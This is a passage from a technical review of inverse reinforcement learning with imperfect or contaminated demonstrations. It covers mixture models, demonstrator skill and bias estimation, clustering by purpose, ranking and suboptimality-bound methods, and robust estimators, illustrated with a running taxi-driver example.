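Bogert and Doshi simulated 20 walks by an expert in a five-by-five grid. Each step had 40 observations, divided equally among the expert and the other sources. The program received rough information about where each observation came from, which usually gave the true source a probability of 60%. Even with 13 other sources, when only about three of the 40 observations came from the expert, it did nearly as well as a program that saw the expert's true trajectories. A program that attributed every observation to the expert made no error when there were no other sources, but its error rose quickly as they were added.

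They also simulated a robot arm that sorts onions on a conveyor belt. Observations also came from three other sources: a person behind the robot in a shirt the colour of its gripper, a person in front of it, and onions that it wasn't sorting. With four or more demonstrations, the method's error was very low. The alternatives didn't improve with more demonstrations. One used the same information about sources, but kept only the observations that most likely came from the expert and treated them as certain. Preserving the uncertainty about each observation therefore worked better than filtering the data in advance.

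The same idea could apply to two taxi drivers who share a GPS logger, if the program also models how the second driver behaves. But Bogert and Doshi's method needs a complete list of the other sources, which must not change during the recording. It also differs from methods for ordinary sensor noise, such as the one in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017), where the learner cannot see the expert clearly and has to rely partly on the sound of its movements.

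### Anomalies that don't look random

A mixture model has to specify how anomalous drivers behave, and most anomalous drivers don't choose at random. Suppose 10% of trips include a detour to a school. The drivers on these trips take the worse action at two junctions out of ten and make no other mistakes. According to the first table, such a trip has a 2% chance of being random, so it keeps 98% of its influence. At the two junctions where these drivers deviate, the inferred gap falls from 2 to about 1.34, almost as if the program had ignored the possibility of anomalies.

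To detect these trips, the model would need a second reward function for the drivers who go to the school, or at least a separate reliability for each part of a trip. Either change would add unknowns that the program has to estimate from the same data.

The program can also rate a perfect demonstration as unreliable because its set of candidate rewards is too narrow. Bobu and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that learns to carry a cup to a table. Its candidate rewards cover three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person's body, none of the candidate rewards explained the movement well, so the robot inferred a very low β and assigned them all nearly equal probability. It inferred a fairly high β from a real person's clumsy demonstration of a goal that its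 candidate rewards did cover.

A low β at least limits the damage, because the robot then largely ignores the demonstration. But anyone who takes the low β as evidence that the person is incompetent will try to fix the wrong problem. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask for clarification when no candidate reward fits. They also warn that a more flexible set of rewards may partly explain a demonstration of an unknown goal, making the demonstration look only slightly noisy.

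### Rare but correct behaviour

Suppose that three drivers out of a hundred know a shortcut through a market that is faster in the morning. A reward fitted to the other 97 treats the market streets as slow, so the three drivers seem to make repeated mistakes. Their estimated reliability falls, and their demonstrations then influence the reward even less. This process removes the influence of an expert with an unusual method just as it removes that of a lost driver.

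No method can fully determine from the recordings alone how far to trust each demonstration. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) studies a similar problem in classification. If a dataset of n examples contains only one of some type, that type may make up about 1/n of all cases and be worth learning, or it may be so rare that it hardly matters, and the example looks the same either way. In one of Feldman's calculations, about 17% of examples were the only one of their type, and failing to fit them added about 7 percentage points to the error rate.

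Feldman therefore recommends fitting isolated examples, which is the opposite of what a robust method does. His argument is weaker for IRL, because a reward based on shared features can predict behaviour on streets that nobody in the data used. But the argument still applies when the unusual trips are the only source of information about a feature, such as how fast the market streets are in the morning.

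Discounting a minority can even improve a model's scores. In another simulation, Wang and colleagues predicted colour blindness from family history for a group of men and women, without recording anyone's sex. Family history mattered much more for the men. The reweighted model recovered the correct relationship for the men even when 40% of the group were women, but it did so by discounting the women. On a dataset of one million film ratings, the reweighting method gave low weights to enthusiasts who watched many kinds of film, and its predictions for held-out users improved on average.

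The weights can also reveal the problem. In the colour blindness simulation, they formed two clusters, whereas a single group would have produced weights close to 1. If the low-weight trips in a taxi dataset all pass through the same market, someone should examine those trips before accepting the weights.

A robot experiment shows the risk of treating unusual demonstrations as bad ones. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and one third picked it up and repositioned it first. They then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the demonstrations slid the bin and failed every time.

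Two methods that filtered the demonstrations by quality gave low scores to demonstrations of picking the bin up, because those movements varied more, and the resulting policies still relied on sliding. Agia and colleagues' method instead estimates how much each demonstration contributes to success. It runs the trained policy, records whether each run succeeds, and calculates how giving a demonstration more weight would change the policy's actions in those runs. Demonstrations that make the actions in failed runs more likely get low scores. After 25 test runs, this method removed enough of the sliding demonstrations for the new policy to succeed 84% to 88% of the time.

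These policies copied actions directly instead of inferring a reward, but a reliability weight based on how well a demonstration fits the majority could lead to the same mistake. However, adding a quality score to Agia and colleagues' method improved the results in another task, where the robot tied a knot and some demonstrations really were clumsy.

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, also judge demonstrations by results. They train a classifier to distinguish a policy's successful runs from its failed ones, and discard demonstrations that resemble the failures. This raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points. But a robot may fail at a good strategy because it has seen too few examples, and a filter based on its failures could then remove the strategy altogether. The method also needs some successes to learn from, so Agia and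 colleagues could not use it on the recycling bin. Both approaches require someone to recognise success, which is hard when IRL is meant to find out what the demonstrators count as success.

### When the majority is wrong

Reliability weights identify the demonstrations that agree with each other, which are the good ones only if most of the data are good. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020) explicitly assume that more than half of the data come from the expert.

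Suppose that 60% of the trips in a dataset come from off-duty drivers, who prefer exactly the actions that on-duty drivers avoid. The aim is to learn the on-duty drivers' reward. The gap is 2 for on-duty drivers and −2 for off-duty drivers. A program that assumes every driver is normal or random has two stable solutions. It can infer a gap of 2 and treat the off-duty drivers as random, or infer a gap of −2 and treat the on-duty drivers as random. The second solution has the higher likelihood because it explains more of the trips.

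The alternating algorithm also tends to find the second solution. If it starts by weighting every trip equally, its first estimate of the gap is about −0.3. The on-duty trips then score slightly worse than the others and lose influence, and the estimate moves towards −2. By the end, the algorithm rates the on-duty drivers as almost certainly unreliable.

Even when most demonstrations are correct, a bad starting point can lead to the wrong result. If 60% of drivers are on duty, a program that starts from a strongly negative gap can stay there. Running it from several starting points and comparing the likelihoods would reveal this error, but it would not help when most demonstrations are anomalies.

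Tangkaratt and colleagues warn of similar feedback when a classifier learns from labels it assigned itself, because its early mistakes make it more confident in the same mistakes later. They use co-training, in which two classifiers supply labels for each other, to make it less likely that one classifier's random errors will reinforce themselves. Both classifiers still depend on the assumption that most of the data are good.

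When most of the data are untrustworthy, a program can sometimes still narrow the answer to a few candidates. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) proposes returning a short list of candidates, at least one of which should be close to the truth, and choosing between them with a small set of carefully checked data. In the taxi example, the list would contain the gaps 2 and −2. One trip known to come from an on-duty driver, with nine good choices out of ten, would favour the correct gap by about nine million to one.

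## Combining demonstrators who differ in skill or purpose

Taxi recordings usually show who was driving, which helps because a driver's skill tends to persist from one trip to the next. A driver who chooses the worse action five times out of ten might just be unlucky on one trip, but not over 50 trips. There are four main ways to combine recordings from drivers who differ in skill or purpose, and each needs different information and fails differently.

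| Approach | Information needed | What the program infers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate skill | Who gave each demonstration | One reward, and how reliable or biased each person is | Mistakes that most people share become part of the reward |
| Group by purpose | Sometimes the number of groups | A separate reward for each group | Groups merge or split, and nothing shows which one is wanted |
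| Learn from rankings | Which demonstrations are better | A reward that can favour behaviour better than any demonstration | Missing or wrong comparisons mislead the program |
| Declare suboptimality bounds | The most that each person loses compared with optimal behaviour | A set of possible rewards | A bound that is too tight excludes the true reward |

### Estimating skill

Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the rationality parameter β together with the reward, so the user doesn't have to supply β. They give β a vague gamma prior, a flexible distribution over positive numbers. They also adapt the reward prior to the data, which reduces the harm from a badly chosen prior, and then search for the most probable combination of reward and β.

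They tested this in a 24-by-24 grid with two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. The first chose at random among actions whose value was within some tolerance of the best. Ordinary Bayesian IRL with β fixed at 1 did best at the tolerance that matched this β. The hierarchical method did better than ordinary Bayesian IRL and maximum entropy IRL at every tolerance. When the tolerance was large, all three methods learned better policies than the demonstrator's own.

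The second demonstrator planned only a few steps ahead. Here the hierarchical method did about as well as maximum entropy IRL, and no method learned a better policy than the demonstrator's. Choi and Kim explain that this demonstrator acts optimally up to its planning horizon and randomly beyond it, a pattern that a constant β can't represent.

They also predicted routes from 1,861 trips by 20 San Francisco taxis. The hierarchical method was the most accurate, but the test is a weak one because even a crude reward based on how often drivers used each type of road did better than maximum entropy IRL.

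The hierarchical method infers a single β for the whole dataset. If the drivers include both veterans and beginners, this β may describe neither group. A separate β for each driver is more informative. Suppose a veteran has a β of 1 and a beginner has a β of 0.25, and the action gaps at two junctions are 2 and 1. The veteran takes the better road 88% of the time at the first junction and 73% at the second, and the beginner 62% and 56%. At both junctions, the log-odds of the beginner's choices are a quarter of the veteran's, so the program can attribute the difference to skill.

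However, if the beginner usually takes the worse road at one of the junctions, no β can explain it, because a low β weakens a preference but never reverses it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) therefore also gives each person a bias in the reward. Its method, IRLEED, assumes that person i has rationality parameter βᵢ and acts on the reward weights w + δᵢ, where w is the true reward and δᵢ is the bias.

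The program fits all of these together by extending maximum entropy IRL. Let gᵢ be the average feature counts in person i's recordings minus those that the model predicts for that person. The gradients are

- for the shared reward w: Σᵢ βᵢgᵢ
- for the bias δᵢ: βᵢgᵢ
- for the rationality parameter βᵢ: (w + δᵢ)·gᵢ

People with a higher β therefore have more influence on the shared reward. The program raises a person's β if their recorded behaviour earns more than the model predicted, under the program's estimate of the reward they are pursuing.

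The data don't determine how to divide a preference between w and the biases, because for any w, some set of biases gives exactly the same predictions. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only solution, and they don't guarantee that IRLEED will find it. The division therefore depends on the fitting procedure. In their grid-world test, they fitted w until it converged, then adjusted the biases and β, and ran this cycle twice. This procedure tends to attribute what the demonstrators have in common to the true reward. If most drivers wrongly believe that the bridge is slow, the program will probably learn that belief as part of w.

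The grid-world test used five simulated demonstrators, with 121 combinations of average β and average bias size. IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better overall than those of maximum entropy IRL. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators consistently pursued a badly biased reward. But Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the biases from a normal distribution centred on zero, so they tended to cancel out, whereas real drivers may share a bias.

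In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, three noisy and biased demonstrators earned 46% of the best demonstrator's return on average. IQ-Learn earned 68%, and IRLEED, which estimates the demonstrators' skill, earned 128%. With clean demonstrations, IQ-Learn earned 93% and IRLEED 98%, so estimating skill did not reduce the return.

Beliaev and Pedarsani also combined recordings of a trained program playing Atari games with recordings of human players. In Space Invaders, adding the human data hardly changed IQ-Learn's score (754 to 755) but raised IRLEED's from 768 to 910. In Qbert, IQ-Learn's score rose from 8,092 to 8,248 and IRLEED's from 8,049 to 9,336. Each score averages only five runs. The human recordings also differed from the simulator in colour and timing, so IRLEED's gain may not come from estimating the players' skill.

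### Skill when most of the data are bad

Reliability weights based on agreement can fail when most demonstrations are bad. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the differences between people. The researchers assume that everyone's data mix actions from the same good policy and the same bad policy, in different proportions. They train a classifier to predict who took each action and use its predictions to estimate which policy the action came from. They then re-estimate each person's share of good actions and repeat the process.

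This leaves two opposite solutions. Suppose driver A takes the bridge on 90% of trips and driver B on 30%. If the bridge is the better route, 90% of A's choices and 30% of B's are good. If the tunnel is better, 10% of A's choices and 70% of B's are good. Both solutions fit the recordings equally well, so the program asks an expert to label a few actions. Pan and colleagues used five queries in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well.

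In tests on simulated robots with six demonstrators, the program classified at least 99.9% of the actions correctly when the demonstrators' shares of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%. When the shares ranged from 5% to 15%, only 43% to 79% of the actions it labelled good were actually good. The demonstrators were so similar in that case that knowing who took an action gave little information about its quality.

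Letting the program practise the task and revise its labels raised these figures to between 88% and 99.9%. But for this stage, Pan and colleagues set the share of data treated as good to its true average, which a user would rarely know. The bad actions also all came from a single policy, as the method assumes, which made the test easier than one with beginners who each make different mistakes.

The method also did much better than ILEED, an earlier method that estimates skill but not biases in the reward. With the wider range of skill, the method's average return on a four-legged robot was 6,085, compared with 1,428 for ILEED. Pan and colleagues did not test IRLEED.

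### Grouping demonstrations by purpose

A driver who makes an efficient detour to a school is not unskilled, so a low β is the wrong explanation. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, instead sort demonstrations into groups and learn a reward for each group. Their program alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current rewards, calculate the probability that each demonstration belongs to each group.
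2. Improve each group's reward by maximum entropy IRL, weighting every demonstration by its probability of belonging to that group.

In step 2, the program makes only one small update towards the best-fitting rewards before it returns to step 1. This saves a lot of computation, because fitting every group's reward fully in every round would require solving many planning problems.

Grouping can detect anomalies that look almost normal to a model of random drivers. The school runs in the earlier example were like this, making up 10% of trips and deviating at only two junctions out of ten. Suppose the program has a second reward, which reverses the preference at those two junctions. Each of the two turns is 7.4 times as probable under the school reward as under the normal one, so a trip with both turns is 86% likely to be a school run. A third such junction would raise this to 98%.

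The user often doesn't know how many groups there are. Rajasekaran and colleagues use a prior called the Chinese restaurant process, under which a demonstration is more likely to join a large group than a small one but can always start a new group. With 50 demonstrations and their setting, the prior probability that a demonstration starts a new group is about 6%.

They simulated 25 aggressive drivers, who cut in front of other cars, and 25 evasive ones, who kept away from them. The program found the two groups in fewer than 20 rounds. Maximum entropy IRL with a single reward learned behaviour that was neither aggressive nor evasive. It gave the demonstrations a likelihood of around 10⁻¹¹, compared with 0.0015 for the grouped rewards.

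Even when Rajasekaran and colleagues set the number of groups to two, the correct number, the program often put every demonstration into one group and left them there. The version that could create new groups did not get stuck this way.

It made a different error in a more realistic driving simulator, where it found five groups instead of two. The groups contained 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 demonstrations. Rajasekaran and colleagues say the ten demonstrations in the three small groups were inconsistent with the rest because of how the team had generated them. They see the separation as an advantage, since the program learned the two main rewards without those ten. But a small group could equally contain the only drivers who know a good shortcut.

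The method also can't identify which group's reward the user wants. If most of the recorded trips are private errands, the largest group will have the wrong purpose. Someone has to inspect the groups or provide a few trips whose purpose is known.

### Learning from rankings

People who can't demonstrate a task well can often tell which of two attempts is better. Daniel Brown and colleagues used this in T-REX, which they introduced in 2019. It looks for a reward function under which better-ranked demonstrations earn more. If R(τ) is the total reward of demonstration τ, the probability that τⱼ ranks above τᵢ is

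exp(R(τⱼ)) / [exp(R(τᵢ)) + exp(R(τⱼ))]

T-REX can learn to outperform the best demonstration. Suppose three trips take 20, 18 and 16 minutes, and someone ranks the faster ones higher. A reward that penalises each minute is consistent with the ranking, and it favours a 12-minute route that nobody drove. Maximum entropy IRL would match the average of 18 minutes. But if the faster trips also used more motorway, T-REX might extrapolate from that and learn a reward that favours detours to reach a motorway.

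D-REX, a later method by the same group, generates the rankings automatically. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of noise to it, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. TRAP, the detector of anomalous driving, makes the same assumption. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues) points out that the assumption can fail for random or malicious demonstrations. For example, a driver who always takes the wrong turn would do better if half of the turns were random.

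Later methods use fewer human judgements. Zhang and colleagues need rankings for only a few demonstrations. Their method gives every recorded action a confidence score and learns a policy and a reward from the weighted data. It then checks whether this reward orders the ranked demonstrations correctly, and adjusts the scores to improve the order. They prove that this improves the ranking, assuming that better imitation of the weighted data also tends to improve the ranking. Pan and colleagues describe two other methods. One learns to recognise good demonstrations from a few quality labels. The other learns a reward from people's preferences between pairs of demonstrations and uses it to reweight the data. Bayesian versions of ranking methods return a posterior over rewards.

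Rankings leave out how much better one demonstration is than another. Kim and colleagues construct a case where this leads to the wrong reward even though every comparison is correct. Translated to taxi drivers, one driver always takes the bridge, which is the best route, two almost always take the tunnel, and a fourth always takes the ferry. The program is given only three comparisons, which rank each of the first three drivers above the fourth. Two of these favour the tunnel, so the best-fitting reward function gives all the reward to the tunnel and none to the bridge.

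The example works only because some comparisons are missing. If the program also knew that the first driver is better than each tunnel driver, the best-fitting reward would assign all the reward to the bridge. Rankings are also hard to obtain when drivers are equally good overall but know different parts of the city.

### Declaring how suboptimal each person is

Kim and colleagues replace rankings with suboptimality bounds. The user specifies the most each demonstrator could lose compared with optimal behaviour. The program then keeps every reward consistent with all the bounds, without assuming a probability model such as Boltzmann.

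Let dₖ be the discounted share of time that demonstrator k spends on each combination of state and action. The demonstrator's return under a reward r is then r·dₖ. If Bₖ is the declared bound, the condition on r is

max over all policies of r·d − r·dₖ ≤ Bₖ

This can be written as a set of linear constraints by adding an unknown v(s) for every state, which must be at least as large as the best return available from there:

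- v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] for every state and action
- (1 − γ) E[v(s₀)] − r·dₖ ≤ Bₖ for every demonstrator

Here s₀ is the starting state, and the factor 1 − γ puts v on the same scale as r·dₖ. All demonstrators share v. Standard linear programming software can then search the rewards that satisfy every constraint. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, which gives the bounds a fixed scale.

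Suppose there are three routes, and the true reward is 1 for the bridge and 0 for the tunnel and the ferry. One driver splits trips evenly between the bridge and the ferry, and a second splits them evenly between the bridge and the tunnel. Each loses an average reward of 0.5 per trip compared with always taking the bridge, and the user correctly declares a bound of 0.5 for both.

If all the reward were on the tunnel, the first driver would lose 1, so the program excludes that reward. The second driver similarly rules out putting all the reward on the ferry. Putting it all on the bridge satisfies both constraints, although neither driver is close to optimal.

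Many other rewards are also consistent with the demonstrations, including one that is equal for all three routes, so the program needs a rule for choosing among them. Lazzati and Metelli point out that picking any consistent reward is overly optimistic when the environment changes, while planning for the worst one can be too cautious and hard to compute. They recommend averaging over the consistent rewards.

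Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy known to be much worse. If no natural baseline is available, they suggest using a random policy. In the three-route example, this rule correctly puts all the reward on the bridge.

### Two conditions for recovering the right rewards

Kim and colleagues prove two results about how far the surviving rewards can be from making the optimal policy optimal. Both results assume that every declared bound is valid.

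One result covers the case where some weighted mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The error is then at most the gap between the mixture's behaviour and optimal behaviour, plus the weighted average of the demonstrators' individual bounds. The guarantee stays weak when the mixture consists of many poor demonstrators, because the average of their large bounds is also large.

The other result doesn't need anyone to be nearly optimal, but it requires the demonstrators to cover each other's gaps. For every seriously wrong reward, there must be a demonstrator who would exceed their bound under it. The theorem guarantees this if two conditions hold:

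- Under some reward that makes the optimal policy optimal, the demonstrator already loses almost as much as the bound allows.
- Changing from that reward to the wrong one increases the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator.

A user can't check these conditions from the recordings alone, because they refer to the optimal policy. The bounds also have to be nearly exact, because if every demonstrator's bound is much too loose, the constraints may not rule out any wrong reward.

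### Tests with demonstrators who know one thing each

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. They measured error as how much the truly optimal policy loses under the learned reward. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. The method's error fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with 20, while the error of maximum entropy IRL fell from 0.594 to 0.330.

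In the other test, each demonstrator knew only one portal. The new method's error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20, while the error of maximum entropy IRL stayed near 0.55.

Maximum entropy IRL can infer the wrong preferences when drivers know different shortcuts. For example, one driver might know a shortcut over the bridge and another a shortcut through the market, with each taking the slower road where they don't know the shortcut. Each shortcut then appears in half of the combined trips, so maximum entropy IRL infers that drivers are indifferent between it and the slower road. If 20 drivers each know a different shortcut, each shortcut appears in only 5% of trips and looks like a mistake. Estimating skill wouldn't help, because all the drivers are equally skilled.

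Kim and colleagues' method can find a reward that favours both shortcuts if the baseline is a driver who knows neither shortcut. The bounds stop the program from putting all the reward on one shortcut, because the driver who doesn't know it would then lose too much. If the baseline is instead a driver who chooses at random, the selection rule can't distinguish between rewards, because that driver takes each shortcut half the time, as the two drivers do on average.

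A reward that is equal everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it would score zero on this error measure despite being useless for planning. The selection rule is designed to avoid such rewards, but the measure still doesn't show how well a robot would behave if it planned with the learned reward. The inverse learning error that Arora and Doshi recommend would show this.

Kim and colleagues used a different measure in a test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They checked how often the learned model preferred the optimal answer to one that was nearly right. The tasks were arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as addition and division. Each of five simulated demonstrators knew how to use one tool and made incorrect calls to the others.

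Their method preferred the optimal answer 70.2% of the time on average, rising from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy IRL did so 32.3% of the time, below the 50% expected from a model with no preference. When all five demonstrators are included, four of the five make incorrect calls to any given tool, so a method that rewards common behaviour learns to prefer the errors.

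### Bounds that are too tight

A user rarely knows how suboptimal a demonstrator is. Suppose the user in the three-route example declares bounds of 0.3, but both drivers lose 0.5. The true reward, which is all on the bridge, then violates both constraints. The bridge's reward can be at most about 0.73, with 0.13 for each of the other routes. The program can still rank the bridge first, but it underestimates the bridge's advantage over the other routes.

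When the bound is zero, the method requires strict optimality, and the only reward that remains is the same for all three routes. That reward satisfies any set of bounds, so the program again gives no warning.

Extra information can reveal the error. Suppose the user also knows that a driver who always takes the bridge does at least 0.4 better than the one who splits trips between the bridge and the ferry. This is true, but it contradicts the bound of 0.3, so no reward satisfies all the constraints. The program returns no solution, which tips the user off that something is wrong. A constraint that penalises actions nobody demonstrated can also leave no solution if the penalty is too large.

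Kim and colleagues recommend starting with generous bounds and tightening them gradually, while checking the policy's performance and whether the rewards still satisfy the constraints. Choosing the bounds in a more principled way remains an open problem. A bound that is too generous is safer than one that is too tight, because it can't exclude the true reward, but it may exclude few other rewards. On Kim and colleagues' scale, no policy can lose more than 1, so a bound of 1 has no effect.

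### When poor demonstrations add information

A new demonstrator narrows the set of possible rewards if their loss under at least one of the remaining rewards exceeds their bound. A poor demonstrator can therefore be useful, but only if the user knows roughly how poor they are. For example, a terrible driver with a bound of 1 rules out no rewards.

Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that guarantees some narrowing. The bound must be smaller than the share of time the new demonstrator spends on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already seen. If the earlier drivers covered 200 pairs and the new driver spends 30% of the time on others, the bound must be below 0.0015. Larger bounds can still help, as they did in the grid-world tests, where every bound was 0.1.

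Poor demonstrators can help even when the data include an optimal one. An optimal driver who always takes the bridge shows that it is the best route, but not by how much. If another driver always takes the tunnel and is known to earn at most 0.2 less reward, the bridge is at most 0.2 better than the tunnel. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that adding such demonstrators can greatly shrink the set of possible reward functions, but makes the learning problem statistically harder than it is with a single optimal expert.

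Labeling a demonstration a failure implies that it is at least somewhat worse than a success, whereas a suboptimality bound only limits how bad a demonstration can be. If the user can say how much worse the failure is, the program can add this as another linear constraint, which rules out a reward that is equal everywhere. These differences add up across comparisons. If driver A does at least 0.1 better than driver B, and B at least 0.2 better than driver C, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.3.

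But the label has to reflect the driver's choices. If a trip failed because of a flat tyre, the program would wrongly count the failure against the roads on that route.

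## Estimators that limit the damage without a model of the anomalies

A mixture likelihood works well only if anomalous drivers behave roughly as the model expects, but a garage owner who submits invented trips can make them look like anything. Robust statistics is the study of which guarantees still hold for an estimator when a share ε of the data is arbitrary.

Some error always remains. In the two-action example, 79.3% of the decisions in the contaminated data show the better action. If the only assumption is that up to 10% of the decisions could be anything, the true gap could be anywhere from 1.21 to 2.00, and observing more decisions would not narrow that range.

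Anomalies remain a problem even when the learner observes rewards directly. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, studied this setting when a share ε of the rewards are arbitrary. They replaced ordinary averages with trimmed ones, which discard extreme values, and proved that an error proportional to √ε in the action values is unavoidable. Cutting contamination from 4% to 1% would only halve that error.

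### Influence and breakdown point

The influence of an observation measures how far it moves an estimate. Adding an observation to a dataset of n shifts the estimate by about the observation's influence divided by n. At a gap of 2 and β = 1, a good decision has an influence of 1.1 on the inferred gap, and a bad decision has an influence of −8.4. One bad decision among 1,000 therefore lowers the inferred gap by about 0.008.

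The breakdown point is the smallest share of arbitrary data that can push an estimate as far as one likes. It is 50% for a median but practically zero for an average of numbers with no upper limit, because one huge value is enough to push the average that far.

Maximum entropy IRL matches average feature counts, so it inherits the weakness of the average. By the earlier formula for Δw, the influence of a trip τ on the reward weights is

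Σ⁻¹(f(τ) − μ₀)

The number of left turns in a trip has no upper limit, so one trip with enough loops can make the program infer that drivers don't mind left turns at all. Discarding very long trips limits the influence of each remaining trip, but a forger can still submit many. If normal trips average two left turns and the program accepts trips with up to 42, a forger who supplies 5% of the trips can double the average.

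An estimate can also become useless before it breaks down. In the two-action example, the inferred gap stays finite as long as some drivers choose the better action, but its sign can reverse at 43% contamination.

### Median-of-means

Median-of-means combines the precision of an average with the median's resistance to outliers. It splits the data at random into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of these averages. A trip with a thousand left turns then distorts only its own block's average.

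This works if most blocks are clean. At 10% contamination, a block of six trips is clean with probability 0.9⁶ = 0.53, and a block of seven with probability 0.48. Blocks can therefore contain at most six trips, however large the dataset is. More data adds blocks but doesn't make each block's estimate less noisy.

Taking the median of noisy estimates can introduce its own bias. If each block contains six decisions from the two-action example, the median block has five good decisions, which gives an inferred gap of ln 5 = 1.61. This estimate is the same with clean data and with 10% contamination, so the method resists the anomalies. But the estimate is wrong even with clean data, and adding more blocks does not correct this error.

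Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, avoided estimating anything from a single small block. They adapted behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly to recorded actions without inferring a reward. Their method compares pairs of candidate policies, π and π′, on every block j:

π̂ = argmin over π of max over π′ of medianⱼ [ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′)]

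Here ℓⱼ(π) is the average negative log-probability that π gives to the actions in block j. The estimator compares each policy π with every alternative π′ by taking the median of ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′) over the blocks, and it chooses the π whose largest median is smallest.

Each block contains at most 1/(3ε) individual decisions, where ε is the contamination rate. Bad decisions then spoil at most a third of the blocks, even if each one lands in a different block. The limit is three decisions per block at 10% contamination and one at 20%.

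Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's. Part of the bound shrinks as data accumulate, but the rest, which includes a term proportional to ε and any error from the optimisation, does not. They assume that the candidate policies include the expert's and that fewer than half of the decisions are bad. The user also has to know ε approximately to choose the block size.

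The corresponding bound on the policy's return is much weaker because it multiplies the square root of this error by 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 that factor is 10,000, but no policy can lose more than 100 times the maximum reward per step. So, ignoring constants, the bound is informative only if the squared error is below one in 10,000, which 10% contamination rules out.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Liu and colleagues trained policies for four simulated robots on 60,000 decisions and replaced up to 20% of the actions with extreme or random ones. Their method performed nearly as well as ordinary behaviour cloning on clean data. Ordinary cloning on the corrupted data did far worse, and at 15% corruption it didn't reach expert level even with more data. But their implementation searched for the best policy heuristically, by following the gradient on whichever block was the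 median, so the proof doesn't guarantee its success. The experiments also didn't test anomalies that share a purpose, such as a set of efficient school runs.

*Sparsity Is Necessary* (Majumdar, 2026) proposes median-of-means for contaminated logs of AI agents that use software tools. The guarantee is for the parameters of a policy, and it assumes a limit on the share of corrupted blocks rather than the share of corrupted trajectories. This is a strong assumption, because if 10% of trajectories are bad and each block contains 20, about 88% of blocks contain at least one bad trajectory.

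### Errors that grow with the length of the trip

Contamination is one form of misspecification, which ordinary behaviour cloning can handle badly on long tasks. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compared the learned policy with the best candidate policy by squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator. This distance is 0 for identical distributions over trajectories and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. On a task with H steps, the learned policy's squared distance can be about H times the best candidate's. In the worst case this ratio has no limit, because a policy that gives probability zero to one recorded action gets an infinite penalty.

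Replacing a share ε of trips with arbitrary ones changes the data by a squared distance of at most 2ε. The guarantee multiplies this distance by H, the number of steps in a trip. With 1% contamination and 100-step trips, the result is 2, which makes the guarantee vacuous. Rohatgi and colleagues show that changing the loss can't remove the factor of H if the program still sums a separate loss for each step.

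The ρ-estimator keeps the factor constant however long the task is. It compares policies on whole trajectories using a bounded loss, but finding the best policy this way is impractical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor, even for a simple family of policies.

Limiting the total loss of each trajectory is a less demanding precaution. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a student model that learns from a teacher's trajectories and has access to the teacher's action probabilities. If a policy's accumulated loss on any trajectory is at most B, clipping that loss at a suitable level improves the approximation factor from roughly B² to B. Recordings of taxi drivers don't include the drivers' action probabilities, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

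### Posteriors with a bounded loss

Ordinary Bayesian inference penalises a reward function by the negative log-probability of every recorded action. This penalty grows without limit as an action becomes less likely. A generalised posterior replaces it with another loss ℓ:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) · exp(−ω Σᵢ ℓ(aᵢ, sᵢ; R))

The scale ω sets how much the data count relative to the prior. A common choice of loss comes from the density power divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Sonobe, Momozaki and Nakagawa (2025) describe it in *Sampling from density power divergence-based generalized posterior distribution via stochastic optimization*. Applied to the choice of an action, it is

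ℓ(a, s; R) = −P(a | s, R)^λ / λ + Σ P(a′ | s, R)^(1+λ) / (1 + λ)

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The tuning parameter λ is positive. As it approaches zero, the posterior approaches the ordinary one.

The first term lies between −1/λ and 0, so even an action with zero probability under the model adds only a limited penalty. The second term corrects a bias that the first would cause on clean data. Without it, setting λ = 0.5 would double the inferred gap in the two-action example.

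*Testing Composite Hypothesis based on the Density Power Divergence* (2014) explains that the method resists outliers because it weights each observation by its probability raised to the power λ, so improbable observations have little effect on the estimate. *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models* (2014) finds that influence stays bounded in most generalised linear models, taking the explanatory variables as given. In driving data, this result would cover a strange turn at a familiar junction better than a trip through streets that nobody else uses.

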